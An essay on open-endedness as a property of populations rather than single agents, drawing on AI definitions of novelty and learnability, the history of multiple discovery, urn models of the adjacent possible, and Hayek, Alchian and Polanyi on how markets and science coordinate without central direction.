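# Open-endedness as a property of populations and institutions

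## What open-endedness means, and whose property it can be

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from, however long it runs. Biological evolution is the standard example. Over several billion years, single cells gave rise to photosynthesising plants, flying birds and human brains, although no organism aimed at the diversity of life. Similarly, a researcher may plan an experiment or a whole career, but nobody plans science as a whole, and nobody in 1700 had the words to ask many of today's questions.

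The term comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers build computer worlds of evolving programs to study how living things develop. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observed that an ordinary machine learning program stops once it finds a solution, whereas evolution on Earth resembles a single run of an algorithm that has not stopped yet. They knew of no program that came close to matching evolution in this respect. But they saw no reason why only living matter should behave this way, since selection and reproduction look like generic components. They also thought that open-endedness probably comes in degrees.

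The example of evolution is relevant to two disputes about AI. The first is whether open-ended research requires an AI system that chooses its own questions. If a population can keep finding new things without any member steering it, then perhaps many limited AI tools could sustain such research, with people choosing among the results. The second is whether spreading the search in this way would remove the risk of misalignment, where a system's behaviour departs from what its designers or the people affected intend, or only move that risk from the single system to the way the parts interact. Both disputes depend on what counts as open-ended and on what the members of the population are like.

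### Novelty and learnability

Much recent work on AI starts from the definition that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues proposed in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

The system, S, is anything that produces a sequence of artefacts X₁, X₂, X₃, … over time. An artefact is anything an observer can examine, such as an organism, a theory or a program. The observer, O, sees the artefacts in order and uses them to build a statistical model. After t artefacts, this model, X̂ₜ, can predict any later artefact. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly X̂ₜ predicts the artefact that appears at time T. E is the average over any randomness in the system's output.

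Novelty is the condition that

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any moment t, every later artefact is eventually followed by one that the observer would predict even worse.

Learnability is the condition that

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the past predicts the same artefact better than one who has seen less. Novelty and learnability can both hold because novelty compares different artefacts while the observer's knowledge stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper the student reads makes the next easier to predict.

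Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows uniform random noise. Once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing more surprising appears, so novelty fails. On the second, someone keeps switching to a new, randomly chosen source of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help the observer predict it, and learnability fails.

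Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a system's aircraft designs, an engineering student might find them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the student. The loss captures what makes an artefact interesting by specifying which features the observer cares to predict, and the observer has to set it without knowing the system.

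Taken literally, the learnability condition requires every additional artefact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single fraudulent paper that misled its readers could keep a science from counting as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, which allows more history to fail to help as long as the probability of that stays below some small number δ.

They also separate finite from infinite open-endedness. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if both conditions hold for all times below τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. Their finite example is AdA, a DeepMind system from 2023 that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. AdA kept developing new abilities that surprised observers for about a month of training, then began to level off because both the tasks and the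 neural network were too limited. Nobody can watch a system forever, so we have observed open-endedness in evolution and science only over the record so far.

The horizon can also come from the observer's limited memory. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually start to forget the early ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is gains little from having once read about it. On this account, human technology stays open-ended for humans only because people compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold.

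Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show improvement, since a learner might produce one new and predictable strategy after another without gaining any information that improves its performance. They define open-endedness as a property of the environment. For each level of expected reward, they consider the minimum information about the environment that a learner needs to reach it. An environment is open-ended if some learner can make this minimum grow in proportion to time. A choice among a fixed number n of options is not open-ended, because identifying the best one never takes more than log n units of information. An environment with an unlimited stock of components is open-ended if each component has its own unknown value, most are harmful, and the learner may combine any finite number of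 them, because there is always another useful component to identify.

The objection is right that surprise one can learn from is not the same as progress. But the remedy needs a reward, a scale for ranking outcomes as better or worse, that is fixed before the search begins. Evolution has no such scale for the diversity of life, and scientists revise theirs as they go. For populations without an overall goal, the definition by novelty and learnability is therefore the more usable of the two, as long as "open-ended" is not taken to mean "improving".

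### One learner or a population

Neither inequality depends on what S is made of. Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to AlphaGo, the program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, whose artefacts are its successive ways of playing, and to a single person whose sudden insights build on one another. They also apply it to a research laboratory and to POET, a 2019 program that trains a population of simulated bodies on changing terrain. Finding a sequence of artefacts novel and learnable therefore doesn't show how many members produced it, or whether any of them wanted anything.

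*A Matter of Time* similarly treats a different measure of lasting novelty as evidence that novelty persists, but ["not by itself a measure of agency"](*A Matter of Time* (2026)).

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) defines open-endedness by what a system can generate by repeatedly combining a few basic operations, as counting up from zero generates all the whole numbers. Here too, one learner may do the combining, or many learners may exchange partial solutions and recombine them.

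It is easy to move from "system" to "agent" without noticing. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition and restates it for a system S, but its title and most of its examples concern agents. The paper focuses on agents because its stated main concern is agents built on language models, though the definition doesn't require the system to be an agent.

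The same gap affects the best-known claim of Hughes and colleagues, that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define such an intelligence as a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that humans, individually and as societies, gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outperforms them across that range must be capable of it too. In their view, a model that has only learned from a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because an observer who has modelled the data will no longer be surprised by its output, as with the television that shows uniform noise. They make an exception for models that gather new evidence or recombine ideas under some outside check.

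Models with such checks now produce new mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow and one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can verify. Even a large batch does not show that the models' output would stay novel and learnable for decades.

The claim about superhuman AI is also only that open-endedness is necessary. AlphaGo meets the definition, yet it can only play Go. The requirement applies to the whole system, whatever its parts. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and they say that a collective of millions of AI instances could count as a single superintelligence. Such a collective might be designed or might emerge from a market in AI services and tools,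 and each member might be no more capable than one human. So even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, that gives us no reason yet to conclude that it must be one agent with its own goals.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

The usual account of how a population can be both novel and learnable borrows three processes from biology. Variation means that members differ and new differences keep arising. Selection means that some variants last and others drop out. Inheritance means that the variants that last pass on some of their features. In living things, these processes are mutation, unequal survival and reproduction, and genetic inheritance. In science, they are roughly conjecture, testing by experiment and judgement by colleagues, and later researchers learning from the literature.

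POET shows how the processes fit the definition. Its terrains change by random mutation, which makes them hard to foresee, and Hughes and colleagues attribute POET's novelty to this. Each mutation is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features, which makes the sequence learnable. The program also moves its simulated bodies between terrains, and some eventually solve terrains that direct training on those terrains cannot teach them to solve. The novelty would run out once the bodies could solve every terrain the program can describe.

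Variation without inheritance is closer to the television with the switching channels. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports on a population of language-model agents that leave written artefacts for one another, run under several conditions. Artefacts in the best condition scored 0.73 on a combined measure of complexity, and a modest share of them were highly novel. Two conditions with higher rates of novelty scored 0.63 and 0.60. Novel artefacts without descendants did not accumulate. The complexity score is based on features of the text such as vocabulary and syntax, so it is weak evidence about the worth of the ideas, but the contrast fits the account.

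Selection needs a selector, which is whoever or whatever determines which artefacts survive to be built on. The selector can be a person, a committee, a formula in a program or, in nature, the conditions of life. It does not need a goal. Stanley and Lehman's novelty search algorithm, for example, keeps whatever behaves differently from everything before it. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced better walkers on average than a search that selected for walking.

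Selectors in research face a harder problem, which Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the verifier gap. A drug trial may take years, but the criteria for success are known beforehand. For a new concept such as entropy or the gene, the questions that show its value may not exist until people have begun to use it. Cao and Yang argue that human science partly copes because many researchers follow directions that look poor by current standards, and the community learns only later which of them mattered. They suggest that AI may need "exploratory populations" that keep apparently useless ideas long enough for any value to become clear. Their argument rests on the history of ideas, not on experiments. If it is right, human selectors who prune AI output by today's standards could end the process they are meant to sustain.

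### Members with goals and members without

An agent is a system that has its own representations of how the world is and motivations towards how it should be, and acts on the two together. Genewein and colleagues use the same two elements, "representational and motivational states", to describe groups such as fully automated companies, and philosophers have proposed tests for when a group counts as an agent. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely, for almost any program that acts in an environment.

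A bounded tool is an AI system that does a set task within set limits and does not choose what to work on next. The language model inside FunSearch, a DeepMind program for mathematical discovery, is a fair example. It proposes changes to a piece of code, a separate procedure scores them, and people have chosen the problem. A goal-directed explorer chooses its own questions and pursues them over many steps. Voyager, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft, is an early and modest example. It uses a language model to propose its next goals, writes code to reach them, and saves the code that works for reuse. A system that can prove theorems no human can is still a bounded tool if it never chooses which theorems to prove.

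These terms let us distinguish three claims that people often conflate when discussing evolution and science: that the population is open-ended, that no member sets its direction, and that its members need not be agents.

A population can be open-ended and undirected even though its members are agents pursuing their own goals. For example, a chemist who wants a brighter fabric dye might make a new compound. A biologist who wants to see the inside of cells might then try the dye on them and find that it colours only certain structures, and a physician who wants to tell two diseases apart might notice that the coloured structures differ between patients. Nobody chose the path from cloth to diagnosis, but each researcher wanted something and had a view about how to get it. If thousands of people work this way, their results may well stay novel and learnable for centuries.

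That alone does not prove that they have to be. Evolution is evidence that they don't, since bacteria and plants have diversified without anything most people would call goals and representations. But it shows what is possible given billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, which does not settle what research needs. Even for evolution this is disputable, because one of the conditions Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 is that individuals make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.

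Suppose a machine replaces the biologist and stains whatever sample it is given with whatever dye it is given. If another person thinks of putting fabric dye on cells, the community still relies on an agent at that step, though a different one. If nobody does, the machine can still find the result by trying every dye on every sample, but this requires a great many useless trials and a selector that can recognise the one that matters.

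## Simultaneous discovery and what it says about inventors, from 1922

If the biologist had not thought of putting fabric dye on cells, somebody else might have done so a few years later. People have often made the same scientific discovery without knowing of each other's work. Sociologists have long used such cases to argue that discoveries depend less on individual discoverers than we tend to think. These cases are therefore an obvious source of evidence about what the members of an open-ended population have to be like.

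### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people seem to have made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Adams and Leverrier both predicted the existence of Neptune.

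Ogburn's explanation was that inventions depend on what people already have to work with. Once boats and steam engines exist, somebody is very likely to combine them into a steamboat. Until then, nobody can build one, however much people want faster transport. Every generation has some very able people, so ability alone can't explain why an invention appears when it does. Ogburn also suggested that a larger stock of inventions leaves more to combine, so the stock might grow somewhat like money at compound interest. But his evidence did not fully support this, because US patents granted rose from 473 in 1840 to 39,882 in 1920, which is closer to a straight line than to a compound-interest curve.

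The best-known pair on the list is Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. In 1858 Wallace lay ill with fever in the Malay Archipelago, thinking about Thomas Malthus's essays on what keeps human populations in check. It occurred to him that in every generation the fittest would survive. Darwin had already reached the same conclusion. Russell and Muthukrishna point out that Wallace, like Darwin, had read Malthus and the evolutionary writer Robert Chambers and had visited isolated islands. They attribute such coincidences to a "collective brain" of people who learn from one another.

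The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He argued that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Publication usually hides this, because people stop looking for something once they read that somebody has found it. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists made them again.

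Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that the significance of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) had itself been rediscovered repeatedly, by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among others. But if we count every discovery with one discoverer as a multiple that publication cut short, no list of discoveries could count against the claim that all discoveries are multiples in principle.

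### How much chance explains

Some coincidences would happen even if no discovery were inevitable. If many people search at random, some of them will find the same thing, just as some guests at a large party will share a birthday. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested describing this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that a rare event happens zero, one, two or more times. Suppose that each possible discovery has μ discoverers on average, and that they work independently. The probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is then

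P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

If 1,000 possible discoveries have a mean of one discoverer each, the probability that nobody makes a given one is e^(−1), or about 0.368, so about 368 are never made. The probability of exactly one discoverer is the same, so about another 368 have one. The remaining 264 are multiples, meaning that two or more people make them. About 184 have two discoverers, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. A historian would see only the 632 discoveries that somebody made. Because 42% of those are multiples, the historian might conclude that discoveries are inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible ones were never made.

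The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises tests of this idea in *Select Publication Abstracts*. In the cases collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas, the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per case. In 1979 he used data on 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: individual genius, chance, and the zeitgeist, meaning that the state of knowledge makes a discovery due. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist.

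The number of names per discovery seems to count against inevitability. For researchers to miss only 1% of discoveries, the mean number of discoverers per discovery would have to be about 4.6. Discoveries with four discoverers would then be more common than discoveries with two, but most entries on the 1922 list have two names. However, this reasoning assumes that researchers don't hear of each other's successes. If news of a discovery stops the search, even an inevitable discovery may have only the two or three discoverers who made it before the news reached them.

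Brannigan and Wanner proposed a modified Poisson model that takes communication into account. Simonton replied that the estimated effect was very small and in the opposite direction from what their theory required. But his own simulations suggest that lists of multiples can't settle the matter. He built six models, with complications such as discoveries running out and researchers hearing of one another's successes and failures. The models produced the same distribution of multiples but differed in how many discoveries nobody made. We therefore can't infer from the lists that researchers miss a third of what they could find. Multiples are also weak evidence of inevitability, since chance alone would produce plenty of them.

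### How often it happens

It is also often unclear whether two people made "the same" discovery. Ogburn and Thomas left the circulation of the blood off their list because what Cesalpino contributed in 1571 differed too much from what Harvey contributed in 1616. But they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace's version was scientifically more detailed than Kant's. The more loosely we describe a discovery, the more discoverers it has. For example, far more people can claim to have built a flying machine than one that a pilot could steer.

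The lists are also selective. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas, so they show that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is. Attempts closer to a full survey give low rates. In a 1966 questionnaire, 63% of the academics who responded said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates from this a risk of about 2.5% per project. For US patents, disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of about 0.02%.

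The best recent data come from structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared database, which keeps them hidden until around the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these deposits to find cases in which one team had finished the same structure before another team's result became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The papers that came second received 21% fewer citations, so they lost some recognition but not all of it. Researchers in the field put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

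These rates only cover discoveries made at nearly the same time. To judge whether a discoverer is replaceable, we need to know whether somebody else would eventually have made the discovery. Clancy roughly calculates that if there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else will publish an idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. With a yearly chance of 10%, it falls to 12%. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which it may not.

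Important ideas probably belong nearer the 10% case, because they attract more people. Proteins that look likely to earn many citations attract more teams, and Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that researchers complete these proteins' structures faster but at lower quality. So if people can see beforehand that a discovery will matter, someone else would probably make it if any one discoverer were lost. This is much less likely for discoveries whose importance only becomes clear later, which are also the ones that, on Cao and Yang's account, selectors are likely to discard.

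During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians couldn't easily read each other's work. If the state of knowledge determined what came next, they should still have made much the same discoveries. Clancy describes evidence that in some fields they did not. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and could find nobody in America to help, while Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. We don't know how many of the most important results both sides found, so this evidence is compatible with the view that only major discoveries are robust.

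### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible helps explain why discoveries can be predictable in some ways but not in others. The adjacent possible is the set of things one step away from what already exists. Online video sharing was not in it when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second, however skilled the programmers were. Each step brings new things within reach, so the set grows. Many researchers face roughly the same adjacent possible at the same time, which makes some simultaneous discoveries likely. But if the set is large, they may still go in different directions.

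Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this into a mathematical model. Imagine an urn full of coloured balls. Each colour is a possible idea, song or invention, and the sequence of draws is the history that actually happens. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. This is reinforcement: things that people have used before become more likely to come up again.
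3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour. These are the possibilities that the new thing opens up.

In the preprint of their paper, Tria and colleagues (2013) derive how the number of distinct colours drawn, D, grows with the number of draws, t. The urn starts with N₀ balls, all of different colours. Each first draw of a colour adds ν + 1 undrawn colours and uses up one, for a net gain of ν. The urn therefore contains N₀ + νD balls of undrawn colours out of N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls in total, and the probability that the next draw is a new colour is the first number divided by the second.

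If ν is smaller than ρ, D becomes tiny compared with t, and this probability approaches νD/(ρt). When t grows by 1%, D then grows by about ν/ρ percent, so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t, and if ν and ρ are equal, D grows as t/log t.

With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, suppose the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball. If we draw red first, we put it back with four more red balls and add three balls, each a different new colour. The urn now holds ten balls, five of them in colours we have not drawn, so the chance that the second draw is new is 50%. If we draw red again, we add four more red balls and the chance falls to 5 in 14, or 36%. If we draw a new colour instead, the chance only falls to 7 in 17, or 41%, because we also add three more new colours.

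In the long run D grows as t^(2/4), the square root of t, so doubling the number of distinct colours takes about four times as many draws. New colours never stop appearing, but they become rarer. Invention need not slow down from year to year, because t counts draws and a growing community may make more draws each year.

The third rule makes a large difference. Tria and colleagues compare their model with an earlier urn in which new colours appear but do not trigger others. In that urn, the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws. Ignoring constant factors, the logarithm of a million draws is about 14, while the square root is 1,000.

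They tested the model on words in books, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on a bookmarking site. The number of distinct items grew as a power of t in every case, with exponents between 0.45 and 0.78. Related items also came closer together than in shuffled data, as we would expect if one new thing leads to another. The simple urn doesn't reproduce this clustering, so they added a version in which a draw makes related colours more likely to come next.

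This is reasonable evidence that novelties trigger novelties, but it doesn't test the idea on major inventions. Two of the data sets only record things that were new to a particular listener or text. The model also doesn't describe how people combine or modify ideas, and none of its colours can be better or worse than another. Its reinforcement may also be too simple. In *Simulating emergence of novelties using agent-based models*, two earlier models of novelty kept attention on the oldest members of a network, whereas in real networks of co-authors and Twitter users attention kept moving to newer members.

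### Replaceable discoverers and discoverers without goals

The people who wrote the books and edited the Wikipedia pages had goals, although the urn model represents their choices as random draws. Those choices may look random when we add up millions of them, and how many possibilities a new thing opens up may depend on somebody seeing what to do with it. So the model's good fit to the totals doesn't show that the same totals would have appeared if nobody had been pursuing a goal.

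Darwin was replaceable because Wallace was also trying to explain where species come from. Merton thought discoveries became virtually inevitable only when enough knowledge and tools had accumulated and many investigators had turned their attention to the problem. He also considered it evident that individual people, not "the group", think up ideas.

How researchers respond to losing a race also suggests that their goals matter. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten before they had finished often changed their projects. They included more structures, paid more attention to what the protein does and sometimes built on the winner's result. A machine with the fixed task of solving one structure would have solved it a second time.

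So multiples are good evidence that a research population rarely depends on any one explorer, at least for discoveries whose importance people can see in advance, but they leave open whether it could do without explorers altogether. If its members were bounded AI tools, somebody would still have to direct attention to a problem, though the people who assign the tools their tasks could do that.

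## Markets and science as undirected coordination, from 1945

Anyone who assigns tasks to a whole community needs to know which tasks are worth doing, and other people have much of that knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) raised this problem as an objection to planning an economy centrally. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine standing idle, and another knows of a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts change from day to day, and official statistics leave them out because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality.

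Everyone who runs a business makes plans, so for Hayek the dispute over economic planning was about whether one authority or many separate people should do it. If many people do it, each needs to know something about what the others want. Hayek thought prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people who use tin have a reason to use less, whether or not they know why it rose. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Nobody sees the whole market, but what each person sees overlaps enough with what others see for the relevant information to reach everyone.

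Hayek's argument is about missing information, not missing computing power. He granted that if a single mind had all the facts and knew everyone's preferences, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. A faster computer would make that calculation easier, but someone would still have to supply the facts.

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) turned to facts that nobody knows yet. He pointed out that holding a sporting contest would be absurd if we knew beforehand who would win. Competition between firms is likewise useful only because nobody can predict its results. People even find out by competing which things are scarce and which things count as goods. Much of what a person knows is an ability to notice opportunities, and they couldn't write that ability down for a government agency.

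### Four firms and the price of tin

Suppose four firms each sell a million food containers a year at 12 cents apiece. They all use cans with a thick coating of tin, which costs 1 cent per gram, and make a profit of 2 cents per can. Then a distant mine closes and the price of tin doubles. None of the firms knows why. Firm A carries on as before, while the others each try something different. For simplicity, assume the price of a container stays at 12 cents.

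| Firm and method | Tin used | Other costs | Total cost with tin at 1 cent | Total cost with tin at 2 cents | Profit with tin at 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thick coating | 4 g | 6 cents | 10 cents | 14 cents | −2 cents |
| B: thinner coating | 2 g | 8.5 cents | 10.5 cents | 12.5 cents | −0.5 cents |
| C: lacquer over a very thin coating | 1 g | 9.5 cents | 10.5 cents | 11.5 cents | +0.5 cents |
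| D: glass jars | 0 g | 13 cents | 13 cents | 13 cents | −1 cent |

Only C now makes a profit. Nobody could have looked this up, because nobody had made lacquered cans in quantity before. A, B and D have to change their methods or eventually close. Hayek described this pressure as a kind of impersonal coercion that can change people's habits in ways commands cannot.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared this process with biological evolution. Innovation corresponds to mutation, profit to natural selection and imitation to inheritance. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, partly because they can't work out the best method themselves. Copying can also produce new variants. If B tries to copy C's lacquer but bakes it at the wrong temperature, the mistake might reduce the other costs from 9.5 to 9.2 cents. B would then make a profit of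 0.8 cents per can, and C would have a reason to copy B.

Profit only selects among the methods that firms have tried. If a fifth method would cost 9 cents but nobody tries it, profit still selects lacquer. Alchian also doubted that a single firm could find the best method by trial and error. He compared it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. And when conditions keep changing, a firm can't easily tell whether its last change helped. On his account, the population of firms discovers what works by trying many methods at once.

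The members don't need to understand why they succeed. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. In another example, which Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

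Similarly, the managers of our four firms could have chosen their methods by rolling dice, and lacquer would still have won. But they could only have chosen among methods somebody had already thought of, just as the roads out of Chicago already exist. So Alchian's argument is good evidence that selection can work without foresight, but it doesn't show whether random variation would produce enough methods worth selecting. Alchian did not deny that people act with a purpose. For Hayek, those purposes are essential, because the market works by letting people use their own knowledge for their own ends, even though the market as a whole has no definite objectives.

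Hayek is also of limited help in understanding open-ended research. He explicitly set aside the role of competition in technological progress, and he contrasted the temporary facts that people discover through markets with the general regularities that scientists look for. If the mine reopens and tin falls back to 1 cent, the thick coating is the cheapest method again. Knowing that lacquer was cheapest is then of little use, although people still know how to make lacquered cans and may later combine that knowledge with something else.

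Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers unknown facts, since we would already have to know what there was to discover. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. He thought history clearly favoured the competitive ones, but the two kinds of society differ in many other ways.

### Polanyi's republic of science

Science accumulates lasting knowledge without using prices to decide what is true or important. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that scientists still coordinate their work in much the same way as buyers and sellers. He compared them to a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If the helpers divide the pieces and work alone, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a full copy of the puzzle, the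 group will do little better than its best member. But if they all work on one puzzle in sight of one another, each piece placed may show the others what they can do next.

Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate by mutual adjustment. They adjust to published results as buyers and sellers adjust to prices, and he regarded the market as a special case of the same principle. A supervisor who told everyone working on a jigsaw puzzle which piece to place would limit the group to what one person can see. Scientists who couldn't learn of each other's results would soon run out of worthwhile problems, whereas people shelling peas would shell just as many if they worked separately.

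The comparison of science to a jigsaw is imperfect, because a jigsaw piece visibly fits or doesn't, whereas somebody has to judge whether a scientific result is worth building on. No scientist understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi answered that scientists' areas of competence overlap, so each can judge work in their own field and some neighbouring ones, and scientists in those fields can judge work further away. These chains let the community apply similar standards in astronomy and in medicine, although hardly anybody is competent in both. A network of scientists who have authority over one another, with nobody above them, therefore selects which results to build on.

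Scientists judge whether a result is plausible, how much scientific value it has and how original it is. Plausibility and scientific value favour conformity, while originality rewards dissent, and Polanyi thought science needs this tension. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. Other physicists could find nothing wrong with the experiments but ignored them, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by doing so. He accepted that the same standards sometimes suppress original work, which is the danger Cao and Yang see in judging new concepts by current standards. We can't tell how often this happens from one case in which the standards worked.

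A jigsaw also has a fixed picture and can be finished, so the analogy can't explain how a community keeps finding new problems. Polanyi explained this by how individual scientists work. They choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them, and he thought they make discoveries only when they are immersed in the pursuit. In his account, no one directs the community as a whole, but each scientist in it is exploring.

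### The case against directing science

On a BBC programme in January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell could not name a single technical use of the theory of relativity, forty years after Einstein published it. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with E = mc². Einstein couldn't have been aiming at the bomb, because it required a dozen or more other major discoveries first. Polanyi concluded that nobody can steer basic science towards practical benefits, though people can "kill or mutilate" its advance.

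Polanyi also doubted that a central body could improve the balance between scientific fields. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on state funding for British universities, asked the Royal Society to identify neglected subjects. The Society's committees drew up lists, and a year later the Society singled out seven recommendations for new schools of research. As far as Polanyi could tell, the universities took almost no notice. He treated this as proof that a central authority can't do better than scientists who follow promising work as it appears. But the episode is better evidence that advisory bodies have little effect without power, since the committees could only make recommendations and universities went on choosing their own staff.

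The atomic bomb is a harder case for Polanyi, because it is also an example of successful central direction. In 1941 the United States began a vast government programme of defence research that culminated in the Manhattan Project (Cato Institute, 2020). Polanyi could reply that he had set aside industrial and government laboratories, and that he accepted that scientists might willingly work on public tasks in an emergency. Both the basic science behind the bomb and the project that built it make sense if direction works well once people can specify what they want and most of the basic science exists, and works badly before then.

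Polanyi did not object to public funding. He thought the source of the money didn't matter as long as scientists' own opinion determined which people and subjects received it. His model was the physics chair at Manchester, whose successive holders specialised in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. He thought the university was right to choose the ablest people available and not worry about neglected subjects. However, funders also decide how much money there is, and often which broad fields it is for, so they can influence what scientists work on without choosing individual problems.

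### Knowledge that markets underprice

Science needs outside money partly because markets reward some discoveries badly. When other firms copy a discovery, its benefits spread, but the firm that made it earns less. Firm C's profit of half a cent per can comes to $5,000 a year. Suppose the lacquer cost $20,000 to develop, and after two years the other firms copy it and competition drives the price down to cost. C has then lost $10,000. Yet if all four firms use the lacquer instead of the thinner coating, together they save $40,000 a year.

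*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) is the classic treatment of the problem. It interprets invention broadly as the production of knowledge, so the right amount to spend on invention depends partly on how the market for knowledge works. Knowledge is often expensive to produce but cheap to share. A high price may reward the inventor, but it also excludes people who could have used the knowledge at almost no extra cost.

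The economist Richard Nelson made a related argument about basic research in 1959. Looking back in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he maintained that such research is valuable because it makes later inventions possible, often a wide and unpredictable range of them, and that its results should therefore be public. But he acknowledged that people can patent some basic results, which his original argument had not fully allowed for, and that this has caused problems. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes serious theoretical objections to public subsidies for research, but finds that the evidence still supports a general presumption that markets alone would spend too little on new knowledge.

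Prices are therefore a poor way to select basic research. Recognition from other scientists can partly replace them, because it rewards people for publishing their results without requiring anyone to buy them.

### Planning inside firms

Markets also contain a good deal of central direction. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that workers usually move from one department to another because they are ordered to, not because prices have changed. He quoted another economist who called firms "islands of conscious power". Their existence raises the question of why firms are needed if prices coordinate production so well.

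Coase argued that using the market has costs. People have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and it is hard for them to specify far in advance what they will need. It may be cheaper to hire somebody who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits, and to decide the details later. But as a firm grows, organising each additional task tends to cost more, and managers make worse use of the firm's resources. The firm stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

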